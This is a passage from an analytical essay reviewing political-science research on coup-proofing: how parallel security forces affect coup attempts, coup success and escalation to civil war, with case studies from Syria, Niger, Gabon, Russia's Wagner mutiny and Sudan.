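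The rank of the plotters also seems to matter. *How to Keep Officers in the Barracks* (Albrecht and Eibl, 2018) separated coups by elite officers from coups by lower-ranking combat officers in the same region. Counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence worked better against elite officers, while social spending reduced the risk from combat officers. Political liberalisation made combat officers less likely to attempt a coup and elite officers more likely.

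Counterbalancing may work better against generals than against captains because generals usually try to bring several large units with them, and a divided command makes this harder. A captain who acts with one company does not seek the support of other commanders. Studies that combine both kinds of coup could therefore reach different results simply because their samples contain different proportions of each. If counterbalancing halved attempts by elite officers and had no effect on the rest, total attempts would fall by 40 percent where elite officers made four-fifths of them, but by only 10 percent where they made one-fifth.

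Some researchers remain sceptical. Jerg Gutmann worked on a 2016 *Public Choice* study by Martin Gassebner and others. In a review of De Bruin's book, he wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups. He also wished that De Bruin had compared the old and new measures directly to show where their results differ.

Jin combined sixteen signs of coup-proofing into one index for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. The signs include several types of security force, civilians in cabinet posts, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. A statistical model gives more weight to the signs that best separate heavily coup-proofed regimes from the rest. The index runs from about −1.8 to 1.9, and each additional point is associated with 35 percent lower odds of a coup attempt. The 95 percent interval for that reduction is wide, from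 about 7 to 54 percent.

Countries with a higher score also had fewer successful coups per year, but this result disappeared once Jin controlled for democracy and income per person, while the result for attempts remained. The result for attempts is only weak evidence about parallel forces, because they make up only part of the index. The direction of cause is also unclear for some of the other parts. For example, a civilian may be defence minister because the army is already too weak to demand the post, in which case the appointment reflects a low coup risk and does not explain it.

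### More failed coups but no fewer attempts

De Bruin's work comes closest to testing parallel forces as Quinlivan described them. She notes in *6+1 Questions* that her work, unlike many earlier studies, also covers rulers who counterbalanced and fell from power.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new security force even raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, reports the same pattern.

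The lower success rate could understate or overstate how well counterweights defeat coups. If counterweights deter the weaker conspiracies, the remaining attempts should succeed more often. De Bruin found that attempts succeeded less often, so in that case counterweights may be even better at defeating coups than her results suggest. But a new force might instead provoke angry officers into badly prepared attempts, and more coups would then fail even if the force did nothing to stop them.

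Her close study of sixteen attempts shows that some soldiers did resist, and that their resistance mattered more than the plotters' difficulty in coordinating. According to The Strategy Bridge, twelve of the sixteen failed and four succeeded. About half of all attempts worldwide succeed, so these cases are good evidence of how counterweights stop coups, but not of how often. The cases she describes at length come from Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under King Hassan II and Panama under Manuel Noriega.

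De Bruin also considered whether army strength could explain her results, for example if rulers with weak armies both built more counterweights and survived more coups. She found that military strength correlated only weakly with both counterbalancing and coup success, so this explanation looks unlikely.

### The year after a ruler creates a new force

Whether coup attempts increase after a ruler creates a new force depends on the type of force. When De Bruin separated the types, new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, The Strategy Bridge reports. New presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect. They may still raise the risk, because a small effect, or one that varies a lot between countries, could easily go undetected in such data.

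Officers may resent a party militia more than an armed police force, because police can look like an ordinary part of government, while a militia is a sign that the ruler wants armed civilians to do the officers' job. When a ruler creates a new intelligence service, officers who are already plotting, or who fear being accused of it, have a reason to act before the service has placed its informers.

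De Bruin compares four rulers who created new counterweights. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba set up paramilitary police and kept power. Modibo Keita of Mali built a popular militia, Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built a presidential guard, and both fell to coups.

Ghana and Sierra Leone are useful to compare because both were former British colonies in West Africa with small armies on the British model. In Ghana, Nkrumah's officers complained that his guard received better equipment than their units. In February 1966, while he was travelling in Asia, the army and police seized the capital. The guard resisted at his official residence but surrendered the same day. In Sierra Leone, Stevens defeated a coup attempt by his army commander in 1971 with help from troops from neighbouring Guinea, and then relied increasingly on his new armed police. He stayed in office until he retired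 in 1985.

The two cases support the idea that armed police provoke less resentment than other counterweights, but Ghana fits the statistics poorly because Nkrumah's new force was a presidential guard, a type that on average brought no significant increase in coup risk. The type of force may therefore matter less than what it takes from the army. A guard that uses up the army's budget for new weapons could cause as much resentment as a militia, while one that the ruler recruits and pays for separately might cause little.

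The two rulers also differed in other ways. Nkrumah was abroad when the coup began, and Stevens had foreign troops to help him at the most dangerous moment. Stevens had also removed his most threatening commander before he came to depend on the armed police, so they may have met less opposition than Nkrumah's guard did.

### Does the guard cause the danger or the danger cause the guard?

In an early conference paper, summarised in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, De Bruin found that counterbalancing frequently backfires and provokes the coups it should prevent. In her book she still argues for this explanation, but The Strategy Bridge notes that she acknowledges she cannot confirm it over the main alternative, reverse causality. Rulers who already face a greater danger of a coup may be more likely both to create new forces and to experience an attempt.

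A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 20 of 100 rulers have restless armies and a 15 percent chance of a coup attempt next year, while the other 80 have a 3 percent chance. Ten of the rulers with restless armies create a new force, and so do four of the others. Even if the new forces have no effect, the 14 rulers who created them will face an average risk of 11.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for the remaining 86.

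Even if the new forces cut the risk in half, the fourteen rulers would still face a risk of 5.8 percent, so their forces would appear to cause coups while preventing many. De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts has the same weakness as her finding about new forces.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Jin cites research by Jun Koga Sudduth and others suggesting that rulers act against their officers when a coup is less likely, because they can then do so more safely. If this is the usual pattern, rulers with counterweights were safer to begin with, and the forces themselves prevent fewer coups than the statistics suggest.

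Some evidence suggests that rulers respond to danger, and to actual coups in particular, when they decide how to organise their forces. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster studied 145 states between 1976 and 2005 and found that rulers follow the example of other countries that have also experienced coups, but found no such effect among non-democracies in general. The effective number changes slowly, since about three-quarters of any difference in one year carries over to the next, so researchers have few sudden changes to learn from.

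Piplani and Talmadge (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, used event history models, which estimate the chance that something will happen at a given time if it has not happened yet. They found that coup risk declines during long wars between states, and they found no evidence that war increases it. They argue that a long war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups.

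Böhmelt and colleagues add that states facing a foreign threat tend to invest less in coup-proofing. If so, countries at war will have fewer coups and forces that are less divided, and a researcher who ignores the war could conclude that dividing the forces causes coups. Saddam Hussein, however, greatly expanded his Republican Guard during the war with Iran.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army might retaliate. It builds on recent work suggesting that coup-proofing depends on good timing, and looks at what happens after a coup fails. A ruler who has just survived a coup attempt, as Stevens had in 1971, could be well placed to act. The boldest plotters are dead, in prison or abroad, he has learned which units stayed loyal, and other officers will find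 it hard to object to new precautions.

If rulers often wait for such moments, average results for new forces combine very different situations. A new president who creates a guard while the army is united against him might provoke a coup, but creating the same guard six months after defeating one might cause no trouble. A researcher would need to compare rulers who created a new force soon after surviving a coup attempt with rulers who survived similar attempts and did not create one. Even these rulers would differ, because one who barely survived may be too weak to create a new force.

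The coup data also omit plots that never become public, so a new intelligence service could break up several conspiracies without those successes being counted in these results.

### Keeping the ruler out of the plotters' hands

Some guards may defeat coups by preventing plotters from capturing the ruler. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, collected data on what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had already created a presidential guard as a counterweight.

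A ruler who remains free can telephone commanders and appear on television, which makes it harder for plotters to convince everyone that they have won. Matthews's finding also fits De Bruin's result that counterweights affect whether coups succeed more than how many are attempted. A palace guard can delay plotters for a few hours even if it did not deter them.

Success may partly explain capture, however, because plotters who are already winning find it easier to reach the ruler once his defenders give up. Some coups also do not fit the pattern. Nkrumah lost power without being captured. In October 1989 rebel officers held Noriega for several hours, but loyal units freed him. A guard is also a poor defence against capture when its own commander leads the coup, as in Niger in 2023.

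### Officers who trained together

Rulers trying to prevent coups also have to decide how to educate their officers. Quinlivan argued that technical training makes officers more cautious about coups, provided that a credible parallel force already exists. Böhmelt, Escribà-Folch and Pilster studied a related question by comparing countries with and without military academies between 1950 and 2004.

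They found that having an academy raised the annual chance of a coup attempt. The increase was 1.5, 2.3 and 1.6 percentage points in their three main models, with 90 percent margins running from about half a point to 3.6 points. These are large increases relative to the average annual risk of 4.8 percent, and they are bigger than the one-point reduction that their estimates imply for the best division of ground forces.

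The three scholars suggest two explanations. Cadets learn a common view of the nation and the army's place in it, which may later set them against the government. They also make friends they can trust with plans for a coup. The core of Egypt's Free Officers, for example, came from the academy's class of 1936, and officers from a single class led coups in Thailand in 1981 and 1991.

The timing supports the friendship explanation. Having an academy has its strongest effect 16 to 19 years later. An officer usually needs at least 15 years after graduation to command a battalion, so this is about when old classmates would begin to control enough troops for a coup.

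The increase appears mainly in non-democracies. The estimate for democracies is not statistically significant, but they experienced only 32 attempts in that part of the study, too few to show much. States with strong militaries are also more likely to have academies. The researchers adjusted for the size and funding of the armed forces, but they may have missed other differences between states with and without academies.

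These results don't refute Quinlivan, who was writing about technical skill, not friendship between cadets. A direct test of his argument would have to compare the effect of academies in countries with and without parallel forces. The study does support the approach of the rulers in his account who taught their officers to handle modern weapons but tried to keep them from uniting.

### Where the studies agree

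The main studies of counterbalancing disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | Coup attempts | Success of coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell | Paramilitary forces | Fewer | Attempts succeed less often |
| Powell | Effective number of ground forces | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Effective number of ground forces | Fewest with about two equal forces | No firm result |
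| De Bruin | Security forces outside the army's command | No fewer; more in the year after a new force appears | Attempts succeed less often |
| Jin | Index of sixteen signs of coup-proofing | Fewer | Fewer successful coups a year, but not after adjusting for democracy and income |

Powell and De Bruin both find that coup attempts succeed less often where the ruler has counterweights (armed forces outside the regular army). Studies that use the effective number of forces find no clear effect on whether coups succeed, but that measure gives little weight to a small palace guard, which may be the force that matters most during a coup. De Bruin's case studies also show soldiers in counterweights resisting coups. That counterweights help defeat coups is therefore the best-supported claim in this research.

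The evidence that parallel forces deter coup attempts is much weaker. The results depend on how counterbalancing is measured, and reverse causality could hide a real deterrent effect or make one appear where none exists. Nobody has shown that counterbalancing alone produces a large drop in attempts like the one in Syria. Attempts increase after a ruler creates a new force, which is a useful warning about timing, but the increase may partly reflect the danger that led him to create it.

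A ruler could still gain from a counterweight that deters nobody, if it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. Suppose he faces a 5 percent chance of an attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed (these figures are invented), so his annual chance of losing power is 2.5 percent. A new guard reduces the success rate to 35 percent but raises the chance of an attempt to 8 percent in the first year. His risk rises to 2.8 percent that year, then falls to 1.75 percent if attempts return to their old rate. If the chance of an attempt instead stays above about 7 percent a year, the guard leaves him less safe than before.

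This calculation treats every failed coup as harmless to the ruler, but a failed coup can turn into a long fight when part of the armed forces resists it.

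## How parallel forces start coups and civil wars

A counterweight can turn a coup into a civil war if its men resist the coup and neither side wins quickly. Its commander can also use it against the ruler he is supposed to protect.

### When neither side gives way

Coups usually cause few or no deaths. *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019) finds that just under half of coup attempts cause any deaths. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell 2017) notes that 38 events in a widely used dataset of armed conflicts, which requires at least 25 battle deaths in a year, were really coups. Since Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts, perhaps one in twelve reaches that level of violence.

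Yet about 25 percent of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup, according to *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin 2016). Both figures can be right because coup attempts have been much more common than civil wars.

According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin finds in her 2020 book that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate, although most attempts still do not. In her 2016 summary, she argues that the danger is greatest where several independent forces are stationed near the buildings that plotters want to seize. The parallel forces Quinlivan describes must be near those buildings to do their job, so a ruler cannot avoid this danger by moving them elsewhere.

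A coup in a single army usually ends quickly because, as Singh found, undecided officers join the likely winner. If two forces have separate commanders, barracks and weapons, each commander may believe he can win, and his men may expect the other side to disband or kill them if they surrender.

De Bruin illustrates the difference with two coups in the Dominican Republic. According to Time, Elías Wessin y Wessin overthrew President Juan Bosch without bloodshed in September 1963, after Bosch refused to outlaw the Communist Party and demanded Wessin's resignation. Wessin commanded the Armed Forces Training Centre, which despite its name was an armoured force separate from the army, with its own base near the capital. Because this force sided with the plotters, no armoured units opposed them.

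In April 1965 younger officers overthrew the government and tried to return Bosch to power. This time Wessin's force resisted. EBSCO's *Civil War of the Dominican Republic* describes how the rebels armed civilians and the coup became a war between Bosch's followers and units of the army and air force. The United States landed more than 20,000 troops. Wessin had helped stop a coup in 1962 and later led one himself, and his resistance in 1965 helped turn a third into a civil war.

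The two coups differed in other ways, however. The rebels of 1965 had much more popular support than the plotters of 1963 and wanted to restore an elected president, which gave them more reason to hold out.

The ruler's risk of escalation is small each year but adds up over time. Suppose, hypothetically, that he faces a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and that a counterweight raises the chance of an attempt becoming a civil war from 2 to 6 percent. Over twenty years, his chance of facing a civil war that starts this way rises from about 2 percent to about 6 percent. He might accept that increase in return for a much lower chance of losing power, but civilians living near the palace would probably judge the trade-off differently.

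### Good units that stay in the capital

A counterweight can also make civil war more likely without a coup, if rebels see that the ruler will not send his best troops against them. In Iraq, Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki took direct control of the special operations forces, which had begun with about 4,500 men, and worked to expand them to 10,000. In June 2014, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. That August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed elite units around Baghdad.

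Powell argues that rulers behave this way when they fear a coup more than a rebellion. A young insurgency seldom threatens the capital, but sending the guard to fight it might leave the palace open to plotters. Saddam Hussein did send his Republican Guard to the front in the 1980s, but by then the Iranian army was about 100 kilometres from Baghdad.

To test the argument, Powell studied 107 authoritarian countries from 1971 to 2011. He measured coup-proofing by the effective number of ground forces, and estimated each country's coup risk from its wealth, growth, political system, armed forces and past coups. He then examined when new civil conflicts began, leaving out the 38 coups so that bloody coups would not count as rebellions.

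For a country with three effective forces, the annual chance of a new conflict was 1.5 percent when the coup risk was near zero, 2.7 percent when it was 10 percent, and 5.8 percent when it was 20 percent. Powell found no sign that dividing the forces raised the chance of conflict where rulers had little reason to fear a coup.

His main coefficients imply that each additional effective force changes the logarithm of the odds of conflict by −0.298 + 0.0775 × r, where r is the coup risk in percent. An additional force therefore raises the odds by about 9 percent when the coup risk is 5 percent and by 61 percent when it is 10 percent, and multiplies them by 3.5 when it is 20 percent. The average annual risk is close to 5 percent, so the large effects apply only to unusually coup-prone countries.

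The same coefficients imply that in countries with a single army, the annual chance of conflict would fall from about 2.7 percent to 0.5 percent as coup risk rose from zero to 20 percent. A fall that steep looks more like a result of fitting a simple equation to few cases than a real effect, though rebels may have some reason to fear a united and restless army.

The evidence is also weaker than the "strong support" Powell claims. He used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-tailed test, the key result would miss the 5 percent threshold in four of his six models. He also did not measure where rulers stationed their units, so the statistics cannot show that they kept good troops at home. Countries with a high coup risk may have weak governments that invite rebellion for other reasons.

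### Exchanging a coup for a rebellion

Coup-proofing can also create rebels by driving people out of the government. Roessler (2011) argues in *The Enemy Within* that the central problem is that several factions share control of the army and none can be sure that the others will not use it to seize power. The ruler therefore removes his rivals before they can remove him. In sub-Saharan Africa, he often does so along ethnic lines, and often removes the allies who helped him to power.

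Roessler combined data on ethnic groups' access to government with his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude their former co-conspirators than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after such a purge, the purged co-conspirators and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

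*Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) reports Roessler's finding that purging rivals and their ethnic groups made coup attempts less likely. A purged officer can no longer use his troops in a coup, but he may still have money, followers and contacts abroad, which make him more dangerous as a rebel than someone who never held power.

A risk that grows sixteenfold may still be fairly small if it started small. If a group in power had a 0.5 percent chance of rebelling in a given year, it would have an 8 percent chance after being purged. Part of the increase may also reflect the ruler's choice of whom to purge, since he has most reason to remove a group that is already preparing to fight.

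In a later book, Roessler calls the problem a trap, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Including more groups may prevent a rebellion, but it leaves less for the ruler's original allies, who may then stage a coup. Excluding groups does not reliably prevent a coup either, because the rebellion it provokes can anger the army. Nearly a quarter of coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. In Mali in 2012, soldiers who complained that they lacked the resources to fight rebels began a mutiny that became a coup.

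When a ruler fills his guard from one community, he affects both who holds power, which Roessler studied, and how his forces are divided, which De Bruin and Powell studied. The guard protects him from the excluded groups but also gives them another reason to rebel.

### Syria in 1984

In November 1983 Hafez al-Asad fell seriously ill and left in charge a committee of senior officials that excluded his brother Rifaat. Several generals began to treat Rifaat as the likely successor. He commanded the Defence Companies, which had tanks, artillery and, by the highest estimates, about 55,000 men. They answered to him instead of the defence ministry. The state paid them well, and Rifaat also had a private fortune, which many Syrians attributed to smuggling and Saudi friends.

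Asad recovered, and in March 1984 he made his brother Rifaat one of three vice-presidents, a grand title that took him further from his troops. At the end of the month Rifaat's tanks moved into positions around Damascus. Asad's three other forces near the capital faced them, and for a time it looked as if they might fight in the city. According to Patrick Seale's biography of Asad, the president went to his brother's house and confronted him.

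Rifaat backed down and left the country in May on a flight to Moscow with dozens of other officers, including commanders who had opposed him. Most of the others soon returned, but Rifaat stayed abroad. Asad had removed Rifaat before cutting his force, and had made the exile look less like a punishment.

The other guards made a quick victory unlikely, but they did not guarantee a peaceful outcome. De Bruin expects a coup to escalate when several evenly matched forces are close to the palace, as they were here. Rifaat and his opponents might well have fought if Asad had died that winter or if Rifaat had refused to leave.

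### Niger and Gabon in 2023

On 26 July 2023 Niger's Presidential Guard, which was already inside the palace, locked President Bazoum in his residence. Press reports put the guard's strength at about 700 men with some 20 armoured vehicles. The state paid for the guard, and it answered to Bazoum, who was reportedly about to replace its commander, General Tchiani.

Bazoum's office announced that the army was ready to attack the guard. The next day, the army command declared its support for the coup, saying that it wanted to avoid bloodshed and protect the president and his family. Holding Bazoum protected the guard from the much larger army, which could not shell the building he was in without risking his life.

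The same guard had helped defeat a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before Bazoum took office. Its strength and position, which were useful to him then, later made it easy for the guard to arrest him.

Gabon's Republican Guard, which probably had about 2,000 men, also got its money from the state and answered to the president. In the early hours of 30 August 2023, officials announced that Ali Bongo had won a third term in a disputed election. Within minutes, officers appeared on television to annul the result. The guard confined Bongo to his home, and its commander, Brice Oligui Nguema, reportedly Bongo's cousin, became the new leader. No other unit seriously tried to resist.

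The trigger was less personal than in Niger. Bongo had been in poor health since a stroke in 2018, his family had ruled for more than half a century, and many people in the capital celebrated his fall. When guards expect a ruler to lose power soon, choosing his successor themselves is the surest way to keep their privileges.

Something similar may have happened in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, when the head of the presidency's military office announced that the army had taken power. That case is harder to interpret because opponents of President Umaro Sissoco Embaló accused him of staging the coup to avoid losing an election.

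### Wagner's mutiny

The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, was an unusual counterweight because it fought mainly abroad, while the National Guard was responsible for protecting the regime at home. Wagner had no clear legal status. The defence ministry supplied its heavy weapons, but Prigozhin relied on his access to Vladimir Putin and openly insulted the defence minister and the chief of the general staff.

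Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men in June 2023, but probably only several thousand joined the mutiny. Putin later said the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in the year to May 2023. The group also earned money from mining and security deals in Africa and Syria.

That June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. Another column drove towards Moscow and shot down several aircraft, killing more than ten airmen. Few soldiers on the ground joined the column or tried to stop it.

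Prigozhin turned back about 200 kilometres from Moscow after Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, brokered a deal. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the two defence chiefs, not Putin. If that was true, his march was a mutiny rather than a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition.

Putin had time to respond, which Bazoum never had, because Wagner started roughly 1,000 kilometres from the capital. He had most of a day to appear on television, move troops and bargain, and Prigozhin had time to see that no important commander had joined him. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later, and the state absorbed or disbanded most of his force. The National Guard's commander said that his men would now receive tanks, so the mutiny also strengthened another counterweight.

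### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the janjaweed, militias that had attacked civilians in Darfur. President Omar al-Bashir's government formed the RSF in 2013 to fight rebels, and he later used it as a counterweight to the army. A 2017 law put it under his direct authority. By 2023 it had about 100,000 men under Mohammed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. ENACT (2025), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, says the RSF grew beyond its creators' control.

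Money helped make this possible. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) cites UN-commissioned experts who say the RSF has long used gold mines to finance its operations. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also paid for its men to fight in Yemen. Cutting the RSF's state funding would therefore have weakened it much less than it would have weakened a guard that lived on state pay alone.

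In April 2019 protesters camped outside army headquarters and demanded that Bashir leave. He had an army, the RSF and an armed intelligence service that were supposed to check one another, but their leaders all abandoned him. The political scientist Brandon Bolte notes that the RSF had fought rebels for the regime for years before it joined the army's General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan in the coup against Bashir. These forces had competed for Bashir's favour, but once he looked likely to fall, they shared an interest in removing him.

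In January 2020 Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces put down a mutiny by the intelligence service's fighters, whom the new government was disbanding. This left two large forces in the capital and no third force strong enough to counterbalance them. Their commanders, Burhan and Hemedti, seized full power together in October 2021.

The later transitional agreements required the RSF to join the army. Burhan already formally commanded both, according to GIGA, a German research institute. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years, but Hemedti wanted ten. Each side had a reason to act before the other gained an advantage, and on 15 April 2023 they began fighting in Khartoum. In *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, Matthews treats the fighting as a failed coup by Hemedti that became a civil war, although each side has accused the other of starting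 it.

Sudan's war began in the capital because the force meant to counterbalance the army became the enemy. The city had seen nothing like it since 1885, according to D'Agoôt in *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan’s Meteoric Descent*. Powell's study would instead lead one to expect a calm capital and a rebellion in the provinces.

The war continued in late November 2026, but the army had the advantage in several places. It had retaken Khartoum in 2025 and was advancing through West Kordofan towards the RSF-held city of Al Nuhud, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). The RSF was still making small gains in the south-east, as Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026) reported. The fighting had displaced about 13 million people and killed nearly 60,000 by the usual count, which aid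 groups think is too low.

Much of the army's progress has come from defections. ABC News reports that senior RSF commanders have been changing sides almost weekly under an amnesty, bringing hundreds of fighters with them. In November they included the RSF's head of counterintelligence, who belongs to Hemedti's tribe. The defections help Burhan now, but if these commanders keep control of their men after joining the army, he may be creating another force that he cannot safely disband.

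Coup-proofing was only one cause of Sudan's war. The Rift Valley Institute's *Hemedti Challenges SAF's Control Over Sudan* (2023) traces the conflict to the long concentration of power and wealth at the country's centre. Sudan might still have had a war without the RSF, though it would probably have started further from the presidential palace.

### Why some rulers contained them

| Force | Income of its own | Who could oppose it | What prompted it to act | Outcome |
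|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Companies, Syria | Some, through Rifaat | Three other forces around Damascus | Struggle over the succession | Commander went into exile |
| Presidential Guard, Niger | None known | The army, but the guard held the president | Reported plan to replace its commander | Took power |
| Republican Guard, Gabon | None known | The army, which did not resist | Disputed election | Took power |
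| Wagner, Russia | Some, from abroad | Army and National Guard, mostly untested | Order to sign ministry contracts | Turned back after a deal |
| RSF, Sudan | Gold and foreign payments | The army, with no strong third force | Plan to merge it into the army | War since April 2023 |

The guards in Niger and Gabon took power without independent income, so such income does not explain who succeeded. They needed to control only one building for a day or two. Independent income matters more in a long fight, as in Sudan, where a force must keep paying and supplying its men after the state stops.

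All five forces had a single commander with a personal following, so this does not explain why the outcomes differed either. It may still have made each revolt possible. Afterwards, Asad and Putin both ended the danger by removing the commander and breaking up his force.

A third force seems to have helped in Syria and was missing in Sudan. But in Niger, the army was stronger than the guard and could not use that strength once the guard held the president captive. Asad and Putin were free throughout, while Bazoum and Bongo were captives almost from the start. A third force is therefore most useful when the ruler is free to direct it, which also fits Matthews's finding that coups succeed more often when plotters capture the leader.

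In Niger, Russia and Sudan, the force acted when someone was about to replace its commander or end its independence, and Rifaat too was losing his place in the succession. A ruler who has built a powerful counterweight may be in most danger when he tries to reduce its power. But many rulers dismiss guard commanders without trouble, and those dismissals rarely make the news.

These cases were chosen because guards turned on their rulers, so they cannot show how often that happens. In Benin in December 2025, by contrast, the Republican Guard fought off soldiers who attacked the president's residence, and Nigerian aircraft and troops helped end the coup attempt. Five forces are also too few to separate the effects of money, distance, rival units and the ruler's freedom, which vary together. To separate these effects, a researcher could start with De Bruin's 375 security forces and record who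 paid each one, how long its commander had served, and whether it ever moved against the ruler.

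## Battlefield costs seen in individual wars

Guards who stay loyal to a ruler may still weaken his military in war, even though they often fight well themselves. According to Quinlivan, higher pay keeps them in service longer, which leaves more time for training, and having the best weapons gives them confidence. Regular soldiers with older equipment tend to feel inferior. The main problem arises when the guards and the army have to fight the same battle.

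### How a parallel force gets in the way

Quinlivan describes three effects on the rest of the armed forces:

1. The parallel force monopolises key capabilities. Syria and Iraq both concentrated their commandos in large parallel formations, and Iraq increasingly relied on the Republican Guard for its offensives. An army commander who needs these troops has to wait for the ruler to release them.
2. It holds the reserve, the troops a commander keeps back for the decisive moment. Most of the army is on the borders and invasion routes, so only the units near the capital are free to move.
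3. It gets new weapons first, while the troops at the front make do with old ones. Saudi Arabia is an exception, since its front-line army units routinely have the best equipment in the country.

How much harm this does depends on how the ruler releases the units. Quinlivan thinks a joint operation can succeed if officers plan it carefully, the ruler trusts its commanders, and events move no faster than the two forces can exchange information. Iraq's Republican Guard and army worked together this way in the 1988 offensives that ended the war with Iran.

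There was no such cooperation when the Guard invaded Kuwait two years later, because the army's chief of staff, General Nizar al-Khazraji, by his own account did not know about the invasion beforehand. The army then had to help defend Kuwait against an American-led coalition, and he had been unable to prepare for that.

### Two ways to use a new tank

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Egypt across the Suez Canal and Syria on the Golan Heights. Both had received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union just before the war. Egypt gave its T-62s to new brigades that crossed the canal and led the fighting in Sinai. Syria gave them to the 1st and 3rd Armoured Divisions and the Republican Guards, so the three infantry divisions that made its first assault attacked without them.

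Those three divisions had surprise and a carefully scripted plan. Nearly all the Syrian T-62s eventually fought, but only after the surprise was gone, in desperate attempts to break through. The Republican Guards fought as a single brigade in a battle between whole divisions. They seem to have lost many of their T-62s on the third day, in an attack by only two battalions that the Israelis considered "very mediocre".

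The comparison shows how a country can waste good equipment, but it is weaker evidence that fear of a coup was the reason. Armies often keep strong units back to exploit a breakthrough, as Syria intended to do. But when Syria later acquired the more modern T-72, it again equipped the forces around Damascus first and passed their older tanks to the units facing Israel. That looks more like a settled policy than a plan for one battle.

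### Talmadge's four practices

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that coup-proofing also damages the regular army from within. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), she traces differences in fighting ability to four practices: promotion, training, command and the handling of information. In *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016), she sets out how a ruler would arrange each practice for war and for preventing coups.

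| Practice | Arranged for war | Arranged to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Rewards ability and removes officers who perform badly | Rewards loyalty and may penalise success in battle |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, with both small and large units | Few large or live-fire exercises, especially near the capital |
| Command | Officers in the field make many decisions, within one clear chain of command | Leaders decide even small matters, bypass the chain of command and rotate officers often |
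| Information | Units talk freely to one another and to political leaders | Officers have little contact with one another and fear reporting bad news |

Preventing coups conflicts with preparing an army for war because the same abilities are useful in a war and in a coup. An officer who wins battles earns the loyalty of his men, who might follow him against the ruler. A large exercise teaches units to work together and also gives them an excuse to move tanks towards the capital.

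Talmadge disagrees with Quinlivan about training. He thinks skilled officers are more cautious about attempting a coup, while she thinks rulers who fear coups limit their armies' skill. Both can be partly right, because a ruler can send officers to a good staff college and still forbid them to hold exercises with several brigades.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who is well guarded by a parallel force can risk having a stronger army. Talmadge doubts that a frightened ruler would take that risk, because even a very good guard cannot be sure of beating an effective professional army. She points out that the Soviet Union and Iran had large parallel forces and still took other precautions against coups.

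### What counts as fighting well

Talmadge's book scores armies on basic tactics and complex operations. An army is good at basic tactics if its soldiers can patrol, use their weapons accurately and take advantage of the terrain. Complex operations are harder because infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft have to support one another, and local commanders have to react without waiting for orders. Talmadge's doctoral thesis on the same cases, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), also scores cohesion, meaning whether units hold together under pressure.

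She prefers these outcomes to victories or casualty counts. A good army can lose to a much larger one, and an army may have few casualties because it is skilled or because it fled. But judging the outcomes requires interpretation, and a researcher who knows how a ruler treated his officers may be inclined to see the expected results.

Talmadge chose two pairs of fairly evenly matched opponents. One pair was North and South Vietnam, which had similar populations, levels of development and colonial histories. She studied battles between 1962 and 1975 in which American forces played little or no part. South Vietnam generally adopted the practices that prevent coups and fought poorly despite enormous American aid. North Vietnam's Communist leaders interfered just as much in their army, but in ways that improved it.

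Talmadge argues that the kind of interference in the military matters more than the amount, whereas Huntington thought politicians should leave military matters to professional officers. Under Argentina's military junta, for example, civilians did not interfere in the army, but it still performed badly.

South Vietnam's leaders treated the army's 1st Division better than the rest of the army, and Talmadge found that it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units. Vietnamese culture and South Vietnam's political system cannot easily explain this, since the division shared both with the rest of the army. However, the leaders may have given the division more freedom because it was already good.

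### Iraq before and after 1986

The second pair is Iraq and Iran, which fought each other from 1980 to 1988. Bharadvaj and Woods write that Iraq in 1980 had many internal security problems but few serious external threats, and its army was organised accordingly. Iran had three times as many people and a larger economy, while Iraq had better weapons and more foreign support.

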